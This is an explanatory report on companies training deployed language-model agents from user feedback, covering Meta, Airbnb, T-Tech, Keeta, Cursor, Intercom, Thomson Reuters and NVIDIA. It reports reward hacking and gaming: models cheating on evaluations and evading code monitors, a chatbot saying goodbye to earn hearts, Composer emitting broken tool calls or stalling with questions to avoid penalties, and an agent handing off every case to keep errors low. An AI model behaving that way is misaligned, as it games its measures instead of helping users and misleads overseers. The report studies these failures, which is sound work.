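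Teaching a model good values first offers limited protection. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained versions of GPT-OSS-20B to follow a written constitution that included rules to be honest and never to game an evaluation. They then trained these versions and the original model on programming tasks that rewarded gaming the evaluation. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3 to 38 percent. The constitution-trained versions also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution made no difference to this. These versions cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks unlike those in the training, but automatic monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating in code.

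All of these experiments used programming tasks with obvious loopholes. A model that exploits one has plenty of evidence, from its prompt or its training data about software, that it is breaking the rules. A refund agent that learns to ask for one more photograph has much less evidence that it is doing something wrong. It is unknown whether such a habit would spread to other misconduct, though its weaker association with wrongdoing might make that less likely.

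### Refusals after harmless training

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training could weaken those refusals even if the new data contain nothing dangerous. The retailer would have to notice this itself, since the original developer never sees the new weights.

The most direct recent evidence comes from deliberately harmful training. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for answering dangerous requests disguised in a particular way and penalized it for answering them in plain form. The model soon answered most disguised requests but still refused nearly all plain ones. Training on the constitution delayed this change but didn't prevent it. The result shows that refusals can fail in one format without an ordinary safety test detecting it. The experiment doesn't show that training on refund tickets would have such an effect.

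The control groups in the cheating experiments are closer to harmless training. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on programming problems without loopholes and saw no sign of the rise in misconduct that came with cheating. Their measure of misconduct included willingness to help people with clearly harmful aims. In the experiments by Golechha and colleagues, the small Olmo model became slightly more prone to misconduct even when its training tasks offered no way to cheat. Both results are averages over several kinds of misconduct, so a modest drop in refusals might not show up in them.

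El and Zou's sales and social media data were not dangerous either, and their models encouraged unsafe acts only slightly more often after training. The largest change was in Llama's posts, from about 10 in 1,024 to about 14. The measure did not test whether the model would refuse a dangerous request.

None of these controls involved imitating customer-service conversations. Imitation tends to damage a model's other abilities more than reinforcement learning does, so it may also weaken refusals more. The retailer can check this with little effort by sending the model the same set of dangerous requests before and after each round of training. Some should look like ordinary refund messages, with an order number and a complaint, because a standard test would not reveal a failure limited to that format.

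## Live trials in advertising, chat and customer support

Several companies have tried their trained models on their own users, because simulated customers cannot show what real people would click, buy or complain about. They usually ran an A/B test, which assigns people at random to different versions of a product. Random assignment removes the confounding that makes ordinary logs misleading. Most of the trained models did better on the measure their company was tracking, but few trials also checked the outcome that the measure was meant to represent.

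### Clicks on Facebook ads

Meta offers advertisers a tool that uses a language model to suggest variations of their ad text. The advertiser picks up to five to run, and Facebook's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best. Meta built the tool's first models by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat to imitate sample rewrites. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, which was trained using records of what people had clicked.

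The records came from advertisers who had written several texts by hand for the same ad, keeping the image and audience the same. Each text had at least 2,000 views. The researchers formed about 7 million pairs and trained a reward model to pick the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views). On new pairs, it was right about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Noisy labels probably explain part of this low accuracy. At a click-through rate of 3 percent, 2,000 views produce about 60 clicks, give or take 8, so which of two similar texts gets the higher rate is often due to chance.

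The researchers then trained the language model against this reward model using PPO with a KL penalty. They also penalized length because the ads were growing too long. The reward kept rising, but the texts eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. To decide when to stop training, they used a second reward model, trained on separate data, and a small set of human comparisons.

The trial ran for ten weeks, from February to April 2024, with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Half got AdLlama and half the newer imitation model. Click-through rates were 6.7 percent higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), a rise from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent of views. The paper's standard error implies a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.7 to 13 percent, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Simply dividing each group's total clicks by its total views gave a 13 percent difference.

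Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more variations, about 19.9 each compared with 16.8, but not more ads. More variations give the delivery system more to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may come from advertisers accepting more suggestions rather than from better sentences. The trial also had no group without AI suggestions, so it doesn't show how AdLlama compares with advertisers writing alone.

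### Why Meta used clicks instead of purchases

The AdLlama researchers used the click-through rate as a proxy for the conversion rate (purchases per view) because purchases are so rare that the conversion rate is much noisier. If one click in 50 led to a purchase, for example, a text with 2,000 views and 60 clicks would have about one sale, too few to rank it against another text.

A trial can measure outcomes that training does not use, but the AdLlama paper reports only clicks, views, ads and variations. It does not report purchases, complaints or any check of whether the ads were accurate. An ad that promises too much could attract clicks and then disappoint the people who follow it. Advertisers had to approve every text, which gives some protection because they know their products, but they also want clicks.

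Two trials from 2026 measured sales. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and learns daily from clicks. In a 30-day A/B test, orders attributed to the suggestions rose by 10.3 percent and the share of users still active after seven days rose by 3.7 percent. A system trained on clicks can therefore increase sales. However, that test compared whole systems, and the ten-day test that isolated the daily training updates reported their effect on clicks.

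The other trial measured almost everything a retailer would want to know, but its evidence is weak. In *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a sales agent called Javo, built on the open-weight Qwen3-32B, served visitors to 100 websites. It was trained partly by comparing sales messages that came before a purchase or booking with messages that came before the customer stalled or left. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 percent compared with no agent, with no increase in returns or complaints. Tannenbaum is the paper's only author and founded the company that sells Javo, and the paper doesn't report that the trial was registered or that its statistics were independently reviewed.

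The figures are also hard to reconcile. Javo's revenue per visitor was 10.0 percent higher than with no agent and 16.9 percent higher than with a rival agent running on GPT-5.2, which implies that the rival earned about 6 percent less than no agent. The revenue measure subtracts refunds made up to 30 days after the trial ended on September 30, but the paper is from October.

### Hearts and goodbyes

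Users of Meta's AI chatbot can give a reply a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and they do so for about 0.1 percent of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to return in their second week. This is a correlation, and people who already like the chatbot would probably do both.

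The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart, to predict whether a reply would get one. It predicted the popularity of whole chatbots well. Across ten earlier versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had measured in live tests. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and the researchers considered it useful mainly for tone.

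They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, adding two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The weights on those two stayed the same across versions, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta assigned users at random to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million messages.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
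| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The p-value of 0.034 for the smaller increase is valid only if messages are independent, but a few users can each leave many hearts, so the true uncertainty is larger.

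Helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts grew. Safety was worse by about the same amount in both heart-trained versions. According to the paper's introduction, the 28 percent gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the results do not support this. It is hard to tell how much the drop in helpfulness matters to users, because the scores come from a reward model whose scale has no natural zero.

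The last row of the table shows the reward hack. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The heart-trained models learned to say goodbye, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", whether or not the user was leaving. One model answered a greeting as though the conversation were over, and in another case the user typed gibberish several times and the model said goodbye each time. The researchers saw such repetition only in the version with the highest weight, but both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

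A goodbye can raise the number of hearts per message in two ways. It resembles the messages that people reward, and it may also shorten the conversation. If each conversation earned the same number of hearts in fewer messages, the rate would rise even if users were no more pleased. Han and colleagues leave optimizing for retention to later work. They suggest counting the predicted heart only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

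### When a release fails in the live test

Meta's later work on chatbots that play characters relied less on users' reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report repeatedly training Llama 3.1 for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. The researchers found users' behaviour too noisy even after filtering, and eventually used only two signals, whether users continued the conversation and whether they gave a thumbs-up. These helped select examples for the model to imitate.

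Each of the eight models released after the public launch went through a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the models increased engagement, by up to 8.8 percent in how regularly people used the characters and up to 19.4 percent in how much active users used them. The other, version 12, barely changed the first measure and lowered the second by 2.9 percent.

There was a warning sign before release. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7 percent of prompts from users, while successful versions had win rates between 50 and 65 percent. On prompts from Meta's internal testers, version 12 won only 43.7 percent of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the reward model's errors, and they now treat a win rate above 65 percent as a danger sign. Gao and colleagues had measured the same kind of over-optimization in the laboratory, with a simulated judge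 instead of real users. The live test revealed the problem because training had not directly maximized engagement. None of these tests measured whether spending more time with the characters was good for people.

### Learning from support staff at Airbnb

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb collected feedback from its support staff during their normal work with a language model that drafts replies. For each case, the system showed two drafts in random order. The employee chose the better one and recorded how much better it was, said whether they would use it and why, marked which retrieved documents were relevant, and added any missing information. A human reviewer and a language model checked the feedback for contradictions, such as an employee rejecting a draft for its formatting and then using the same formatting.

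Three models were trained on these records: one that finds documents, one that ranks them and one that writes the drafts. The writing model was based on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. It was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected drafts with ORPO, a method related to DPO that also teaches the model to imitate the preferred draft. An automatic filter removed about a third of the examples before this training.

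The pilot involved 40 employees and more than 5,000 cases from customers in the United States. Updating the models took weeks instead of the previous three months. The share of relevant documents that the system found rose from 63.4 to 70.8 percent, and the drafts' helpfulness score rose from 0.658 to 0.713. Conventional annotation, done separately from live work, had already raised the helpfulness score to 0.691, so live annotation accounts for less than half of the gain in helpfulness. It may account for less still, because the test cases came from the live process and so resembled the training data of the version trained on live annotations.

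Employees preferred the retrained system's drafts in 60 percent of comparisons and the original's in 33 percent. Both drafts answered the same customer, so differences in case difficulty cannot explain this result. Employees also adopted drafts 4.5 percent more often in the pilot, but this is weaker evidence. The paper does not describe randomly assigning employees or cases to the old and new models, so the pilot should not count as a randomized trial. The pilot also measured only staff behaviour, and Zhao and colleagues list customer satisfaction and time to resolution as measures for future work.

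One of their smaller experiments shows why an employee's preference is also only a proxy for a draft's quality. Training on drafts that employees had clearly preferred raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but made the citations less accurate. Training only on preferred drafts that employees had also adopted raised the score less, to 0.718, but improved the citations. Employees may judge a draft more carefully when deciding whether to use it, because their own work will depend on it.

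### A randomized trial of a support agent

The strongest recent trial comes from the technology company T-Tech, whose agent answers questions about customer referral bonuses. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) started with replies written by support staff and found that many were unsuitable for an AI agent to copy. About a quarter of the factual claims were not fully supported by the documents and records the agent could see. Some of these claims were correct but relied on customer records open only to staff, so an agent that imitated them would learn to state facts it had no way of knowing.

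The researchers therefore broke each reply into separate claims and checked them. During training, the core of the reward was

$$p\,(0.3+0.7\,c)$$

where $p$ is the share of the agent's claims that the evidence it retrieved supports, and $c$ is roughly the share of the employee's verified claims that the agent's answer covers. A fully supported answer that covers half of those claims earns 0.65. If only half of the agent's claims are supported, it can earn at most 0.5, however much it covers. Other terms rewarded looking things up and penalized breaking service rules. The team trained the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B this way, using GRPO on 4,270 past conversations.

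A nine-day trial then randomly assigned 19,118 customers to five versions. One was trained to imitate GPT-5.5's attempts, and another was trained with an extra reward for replies that resembled the staff's usual ones.

| Version | Conversations closed without an employee | Change in employees' time per customer | Reviewed conversations with a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scripted bot | 63.3% | – | – |
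| GPT-5.5, not trained further | 85.2% | −29.2% | – |
| Imitation of GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with style reward | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| Final reinforcement learning | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

Most of the improvement over the old bot came from using a language-model agent, since GPT-5.5 closed as many conversations without training on T-Tech's data. Training let the company get nearly the same result from a smaller model on its own machines. It also reduced errors compared with imitation. That comparison is a fairer test of the training method because both agents started from the same model.

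The version with the style reward shows how offline tests can mislead. When a judge calibrated against human ratings assessed how well replies matched the staff's, this version won 74 percent of the decided comparisons with the final version. With real customers, it closed fewer conversations than the final version and saved employees much less time.

In a second randomized test, lasting eight days with about 17,500 conversations in each group, the final version closed 80.8 percent of conversations without an employee, compared with 63.3 percent for the old bot. Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge that a closed conversation may not be a solved problem. The share of customers who wrote again within 48 hours fell from 34.1 to 28.9 percent, which is some evidence of improvement, although customers who gave up wouldn't write again either. Better evidence comes from expert reviewers, who found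 at least one error in 9.3 percent of the new agent's conversations and 25.9 percent of the old bot's. Nobody appears to have asked the customers whether their problems were solved. The agent could also only look up information, so the trial provides little evidence about how an agent that can pay out refunds would perform.

### Replacing a closed model in food delivery

Keeta, the international food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, uses an agent that pays refunds. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta trained Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, to replace GPT-5.4. Keeta first trained the model to imitate selected conversations from the existing system, then updated it five times, each time using the new model's own mistakes. A stronger outside model found the first wrong decision in a conversation and proposed a correction, which the agent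 learned from by hindsight self-distillation.

Keeta had both models serve customers at the same time and compared the share of each model's ratings that were four or five stars. The imitation version was 4.6 percentage points behind GPT-5.4. The gap widened to 8.0 points after the first update, then narrowed, and the last version was 1.7 points ahead. That lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47), so the two models may perform equally well, but the trial doesn't rule out a small deficit for the new model. Saving money was a major aim, and moving all traffic to the new model cut the cost per order by 70.5 percent.

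The comparison is weaker than T-Tech's. The paper says that Keeta split users between the models, but not that it did so at random. Few customers leave ratings, and those who do may not be typical. The last version was 3.3 points behind GPT-5.4 on refunds and compensation, again with too few ratings to be sure the gap is real.

A test in simulation showed that the error rate is also a weak measure, because an agent can keep it low by doing almost nothing. When the researchers trained on the same corrections with DPO, the agent learned to hand customers to an employee immediately. It completed only 15.1 percent of the simulated cases, but inspectors found errors in 1.88 percent, slightly fewer than the 1.97 percent for the version that Keeta released. Preference training also did harm in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026),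 where DPO on single steps lowered the agent's accuracy in choosing the next action from 76 to 70 percent. Airbnb's preference training worked better, perhaps because ORPO keeps training the model to imitate the good reply while making the bad one less likely.

### What random assignment can and cannot settle

In a properly randomized trial, the groups differ only by chance before they use the product. Any extra clicks for AdLlama's advertisers therefore cannot be explained by better advertisers choosing AdLlama. Running both versions at the same time also exposes both groups to the same season, promotions and staff. These safeguards make the AdLlama and Love-reaction trials good evidence that training on recorded behaviour changes what real people do.

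How much of a trial's result can be attributed to training depends on what the control group received. AdLlama's control group used a model from the same family without the click training, so the difference between the groups reflects that training and its effects on advertisers. T-Tech's second test changed the model, the documents and the tools together, so it can't isolate the effect of training. Advertisers also compete for the same users' attention, so some of AdLlama's extra clicks may have been ones that ads in the control group would otherwise have received. In that case, the gain would shrink if every advertiser had the new model.

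A randomized trial can also mislead if it measures a proxy instead of the goal. Suppose the retailer randomly assigns customers to the two refund policies described earlier, one of which requires another photograph and makes more people give up. With about 120 chats under each policy, the retailer would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the photograph requirement raises the share marked resolved from 70 to 85 percent. That finding would be correct, but it might lead the retailer to adopt the worse policy. To have the same chance of detecting that the share of problems fixed had fallen from 60 to 55 percent, the retailer would need about 1,500 customers under each policy and would have to ask them what happened. Those who had given up might be the least willing to answer.

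## Company accounts of deployed coding, support and legal agents

Few companies publish trials in as much detail as T-Tech or Meta. Most public knowledge about deployed agents comes from blog posts, interviews, help pages and launch announcements, usually from the companies that sell the agents. These accounts can explain how a system works and what went wrong during development, but they are weaker evidence of how much the training helped, because the company picks the measure, runs the test and decides whether to publish the result.

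### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that the company also trains Composer on its work for real users, because simulations can reproduce a computer very accurately but not a person.

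In each cycle, the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Engineers then update the weights, test the new version to catch anything that got worse, and release it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several versions in a day.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say the rewards are noisy even with this fresh data, and that older data would make learning harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour too far.

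Cursor reports an A/B test of this training on Composer 1.5 with users of Auto, a setting that chooses the model for them. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response time fell by 10.3 percent. Cursor does not give the number of users, trial length or margin of error, or say whether the percentages are relative changes. If they are relative, and half of all edits stayed before, about one more edit in 100 now stays. Cursor has enough traffic to detect a change that small, but outsiders can't check whether it did. Faster responses may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

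### Two reward hacks in Composer

Composer sometimes writes an invalid tool call, such as a file-read request in a format the tool cannot accept. Cursor's engineers originally discarded these examples. Composer then learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

Training had not rewarded the broken calls directly. It probably kept lowering the probability of ordinary attempts at hard tasks, most of which failed, and so shifted some of that probability to broken calls, the one kind of attempt it ignored. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Discarding attempts that ran out of time caused a similar problem in one of the training runs that Feng described.

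In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor does not publish the formula, but a simple one shows the problem. Suppose a kept edit earns 1, a rejected edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40 percent chance of being kept is worth −0.2 on average, so a question scores better, however many the agent has already asked. Composer's rate of editing fell sharply until engineers noticed and changed the reward. The refund agent that asks for another photograph exploits the same kind of gap in the reward.

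### Whether real users expose reward hacks

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities to hack its reward, but argue that the hacks are harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to finish their work and will object, so each attempted hack becomes, in effect, a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but both hacks occurred because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

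The two cases give the argument only limited support. In each, the agent found a way to avoid a penalty from users. The system discarded examples with broken calls, and users had no edit to reject when the agent asked a question instead of making one. Cursor discovered the question-asking through its own monitoring but does not say how it found the broken calls.

The argument is weaker still when users don't notice the harm. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but also lets an attacker in. The programmer keeps the edit and doesn't complain, so it counts as a success. If the unsafe version is also shorter and easier to approve, training may make it more common. Most users respond to an edit within an hour, but the flaw might take three months to surface. At five hours per cycle, Cursor could release more than 400 versions in that time. The flaw may also harm the website's customers,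 who never use Cursor and so give it no feedback. Live users can quickly expose hacks that annoy them, but finding hidden flaws requires other checks, such as security reviews of a random sample of kept edits.

Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours to judge finished work. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be less frequent but clearer. It should help with bugs that appear only when the whole program runs. However, a programmer who receives several hours of work at once will probably read less of it closely, so other flaws could be easier to miss.

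### Which Composer models have a known base

The A/B figures are for Composer 1.5, and Jackson and colleagues do not name the model that Cursor started from, so the clearest published example of live training is uncertain evidence about open-weight models. Cursor named Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2 in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It has also named Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2.5, the version trained partly with written hints.

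Cursor made Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 on a large collection of mostly code, then using reinforcement learning in simulated versions of real sessions. The score on CursorBench, a private test built from the work of Cursor's own engineers, rose from 36.0 to 61.3 percent. A private test may be closer to what Cursor's users need, but outsiders can't rerun it. On a public test of software repairs, Composer 2 scored 73.7 percent. Kimi scored 65.1 percent in Cursor's harness and 73.0 percent according to its own developer, so the size of the gain depends on which Kimi score one uses.

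During training, Composer 2 also began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor adds rewards to discourage behaviour like this. The benchmark gains come from training on both extra code and simulated tasks, so they don't measure how much live feedback would add.

### What Fin counts as a resolution

Fin, Intercom's support agent, has a reward much closer to the refund agent's ticket status. Businesses pay \$0.99 for each successful outcome, so Intercom has to define success in its price list. Fin's rules cover the following cases.

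| How the conversation ends | What Fin records | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| The customer confirms that the answer helped, for example with "Ok thanks" | Confirmed resolution | \$0.99 |
| The customer gets an answer and is then silent for 24 hours | Assumed resolution | \$0.99 |
| The customer gets an answer and leaves frustrated, without asking for more help | Assumed resolution | \$0.99 |
| The customer never replies to a clarifying question | Abandoned | None |
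| The customer asks for a person | Escalated | None |
| Fin completes a procedure that the business designed to end with an employee | Procedure handoff | \$0.99 |

Under these rules, the conversation in the refund example doesn't count as resolved if Fin asks for another photograph and the customer gives up, because Fin's last message was a question. An unhelpful answer that drives the customer away still counts as a resolution. The company cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, but this rule doesn't apply if the customer phones the shop instead.

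Fin's *General intelligence isn’t the bottleneck* argues that this pricing makes everyone at the company want what the customer wants, a resolution that works. The company initially lost money on it, because each resolution cost about \$1.50 to produce. The argument is sound for confirmed resolutions, but for assumed ones the company earns the same whether the customer was satisfied or gave up. It also earns nothing when Fin rightly passes an angry customer to an employee. Businesses that buy Fin can read their own transcripts and cancel, which limits how much the company could profit by leaving customers unsatisfied.

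### How Intercom trains and checks its models

The fullest public account of Intercom's reward comes from a February 2026 interview with Fergal Reid, the company's chief AI officer, on the podcast Chain of Thought. Intercom released Apex, its own model for writing Fin's answers, a month later, so the reward for Apex may differ. Reid said his team had trained a "resolution model" to judge whether an answer resolves the customer's question. Its prediction is one part of the reward. Other parts cover features such as the answer's length and number of bullet points, and open-weight models judge further qualities. The agent therefore learns from a prediction of the ticket status, which is itself a proxy for the real goal.

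Intercom finishes training each of these models and then runs an A/B test, rather than updating the model live. Reid explained that customer service can change from month to month but not from day to day. His team wants assumed resolutions to rise without a fall in confirmed ones, and expects the ratio between the two to stay roughly constant. They want to avoid building what Reid called a "deflection machine", an agent that gets rid of customers without helping them.

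This check would catch the problem in the refund example. Suppose the second policy loses customers through unhelpful answers rather than requests for photographs. Suppose also that 30 percent of people whose problem is fixed write to say thanks, and nobody else does. In every 1,000 chats, the first policy would have 180 confirmed and 520 assumed resolutions, and the second would have 165 confirmed and 685 assumed. Total resolutions rise, but the ratio of confirmed to assumed falls from 0.35 to 0.24. Reliably detecting the fall in confirmed resolutions alone would take about 10,000 chats under each policy. Intercom has far more than that, and Reid said one earlier test covered millions of interactions.

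The check depends on "thanks" meaning the problem was solved, but some people write "ok thanks" out of politeness as they give up. Training could also produce replies that attract thanks without helping, as it did with goodbyes and hearts at Meta. Reid said that slower replies almost always lead to more resolutions, including confirmed ones, perhaps because customers think the agent has worked harder. A longer answer can therefore look better than a short one just because it takes longer to arrive.

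### Fin Apex's reported gains

Apex replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 as the model that writes Fin's answers. Intercom told VentureBeat that Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1 percent of issues, compared with 71.1 percent for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and 69.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also said Apex replied 0.6 seconds faster than the next-fastest model and cost about a fifth as much as using a frontier model directly.

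Intercom confirms that Apex is built on an open-weight model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but will not name the model, citing competition and its plan to change base models over time. Without the name, nobody outside the company can test the base model without Intercom's training and work out how much that training contributed.

The Letter Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026) gives the 2-point lead as 2.8 percent, which is the same gap measured relative to the rivals' score. VentureBeat and The Letter Two both report a 65 percent cut in hallucinations, or invented facts, but VentureBeat says the cut is relative to Sonnet 4.6, while The Letter Two says it is relative to Sonnet 4.0.

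VentureBeat's figures omit Sonnet 4.0, the model Apex replaced, so they lack the comparison that matters most to Fin's existing clients. According to Fin, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5 were no better than Sonnet 4.0 at this task. If Fin judged this by the same measure as those figures, Sonnet 4.0 resolved at least 71.1 percent of issues, and Apex improved on it by at most 2 points. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that one large gaming client's resolution rate rose overnight from 68 to 75 percent. Intercom chose which client to feature, so this before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of the usual gain.

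Most of these resolutions are probably assumed because the customer stopped replying. Reid put confirmed resolutions at about 30 to 40 percent of the number of assumed ones. If Apex has a similar ratio, its 73.1 percent consists of 17 to 21 points of confirmed resolutions and more than 50 points of assumed ones. Some of the customers who stopped replying were surely satisfied, since few people thank an automated agent, but the published rate does not show how many.

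Fin claims that Apex 2.0 produces 8.6 percent more confirmed resolutions and 16.5 percent fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0. Confirmed resolutions are a better measure than the combined rate, but if the ratio is the same as before, an 8.6 percent increase is less than 2 percentage points. Apex 2.0 has both a stronger base model and new training data, and the company does not separate their effects.

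Training the answering model probably explains only a small part of Fin's progress. Reid said the resolution rate had risen from about 30 percent at launch to nearly 70 percent before Apex existed, and he credited most of the increase to the surrounding systems, such as the models that find and rank documents. Intercom trained some of these models on signals from customers that an answer had resolved their question. A model that only finds or ranks documents has fewer ways than an agent to raise the measured resolution rate without helping customers.

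The company had a large financial interest in these figures. In June 2026, three months after Apex 1.0 came out, Salesforce agreed to buy the business, by then called Fin, for \$3.6 billion, according to *Salesforce to acquire customer service automation startup Fin for \$3.6B* (Deutscher, 2026).

### What Thomson Reuters spent

In August 2026 Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, launched Thomson, a language model for CoCounsel, its assistant for lawyers. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* identifies the base as Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Thomson Reuters adjusted the model's behaviour to suit its values, continued the model's general training on its documents, and then gave it several stages of post-training, including practice with the company's search tools. The company has also published unusually clear figures on cost.

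The final training run cost less than \$450,000. Thomson Reuters spent about \$40 million on the whole effort over two years, including staff and computing, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters launches Thomson, its own proprietary LLM* (2026) and SiliconANGLE. The final run was about 1 percent of that total. The team had roughly 30 scientists and engineers, and if each cost the company \$300,000 a year, their pay would come to \$18 million over the two years. Lorica adds that the company already had more than 3,000 legal and tax experts and decades of carefully labelled documents, which a newcomer would have to pay for separately.

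Thomson handles about 5 to 10 percent of CoCounsel's model use, according to chief technology officer Joel Hron. It is mainly used to review large sets of documents, such as the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. CoCounsel still uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for much of its other work. Thomson Reuters made Thomson the default for document review, although administrators can choose another model. Its share of use therefore partly reflects that default and does not show that lawyers prefer it.

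The *Thomson technical report* describes improvements in many areas, including some that training did not target, and almost no loss of earlier abilities. The public accounts emphasize legal documents and expert knowledge rather than records of CoCounsel's performance. Thomson is therefore better evidence about the cost of adapting a large open model than about the benefits of training on logged outcomes.

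Narrower projects can be much easier to justify financially. Intercom used a closed model to summarize each customer's question before searching for an answer, and Reid recalled that this step alone might have cost \$250,000 a month. His team trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to do it instead and saved almost all of that money. Such savings would still take more than 13 years to pay for an effort as large as Thomson Reuters'. A company that wants to cut costs should probably start with one simple task it performs millions of times.

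### What 495 complaints taught NVIDIA's assistant

NVIDIA's internal assistant, NVInfo, answers employees' questions about topics such as holidays, company policies and the cafeteria menu. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to improve it using employees' ratings. NVInfo handled about 2,000 different questions a week. In three months, employees gave 729 answers a thumbs-up and 495 a thumbs-down, so they rated about one answer in 20.

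Few of the complaints revealed an error that the researchers could fix by training. They concentrated on two components. The router, which sends each question to one of seven specialist systems, had chosen the wrong one in 26 of the 495 cases. For example, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the system for public holidays. The other component rewrites questions before the search. The researchers read 250 of the complaints and found 10 bad rewrites, including one that expanded RESS, the name of the property department, into "Resource Planning". They estimated that the errors in both components explained about 8 percent of the complaints. The rest had other causes, which this training did not address.

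Shukla and colleagues also asked a language model to look for routing mistakes. It flagged 140 cases, of which 32 were real mistakes and 108 (77 percent) were false alarms. They mistakenly report the 77 percent as the model's accuracy in detecting routing errors. A company that trained its router on all 140 cases without checking them would have trained it on 108 wrong corrections.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to replace the router, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using these 32 corrections and 729 other examples. Both models scored 96 percent on held-out questions. There were also 729 thumbs-up ratings, so most of the training examples were probably cases where employees had liked the answer. If so, the small model mainly learned to copy the large one's successful choices, and the test mainly measured how well it copied them. Using the smaller model is a useful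 way to save money, but the test result doesn't show that NVInfo's answers improved.

For the rewriting component, the researchers picked four of the 10 errors and had a larger model generate 5,000 similar examples. After training on most of these, a small model scored 77.5 percent on the rest, compared with 73.8 percent for the large model it was meant to replace. Because the training and test examples were all based on the same four errors, the result does not show how well the small model handles other questions.

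The speed gains for users were also small. The new router was 70 percent faster, but this cut less than a fifth of a second from an average wait of about 12 seconds. The faster rewriting model saved another 0.8 seconds. The retailer would face the same shortage of usable examples if it relied on customers' ratings. A thumbs-down shows that someone was unhappy, but an employee often has to read the case to find out why.

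### Failures that companies do not announce

Companies rarely announce that they trained a model and then abandoned it, because they have little reason to write about it. Most failures that become public appear in accounts of a later success. Reid said that Intercom ran live tests of fine-tuned models from the GPT-3.5 family and saw no overall improvement over writing better prompts, so it stopped training its own models for a time. Thomson Reuters first tried a cheaper method that trains a small add-on to a model. According to Lorica, this improved performance on the targeted tasks but damaged other abilities. Both companies later tried again with stronger open models and larger teams.

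Lists of examples have the same bias. Forrester's *The market is finally making fine tuned models happen* names Thomson, a legal model called Tenet from the software firm Harvey, and an insurance model from Travelers. Their owners had announced all three, and a list of launches can't be used to work out what share of projects succeed.

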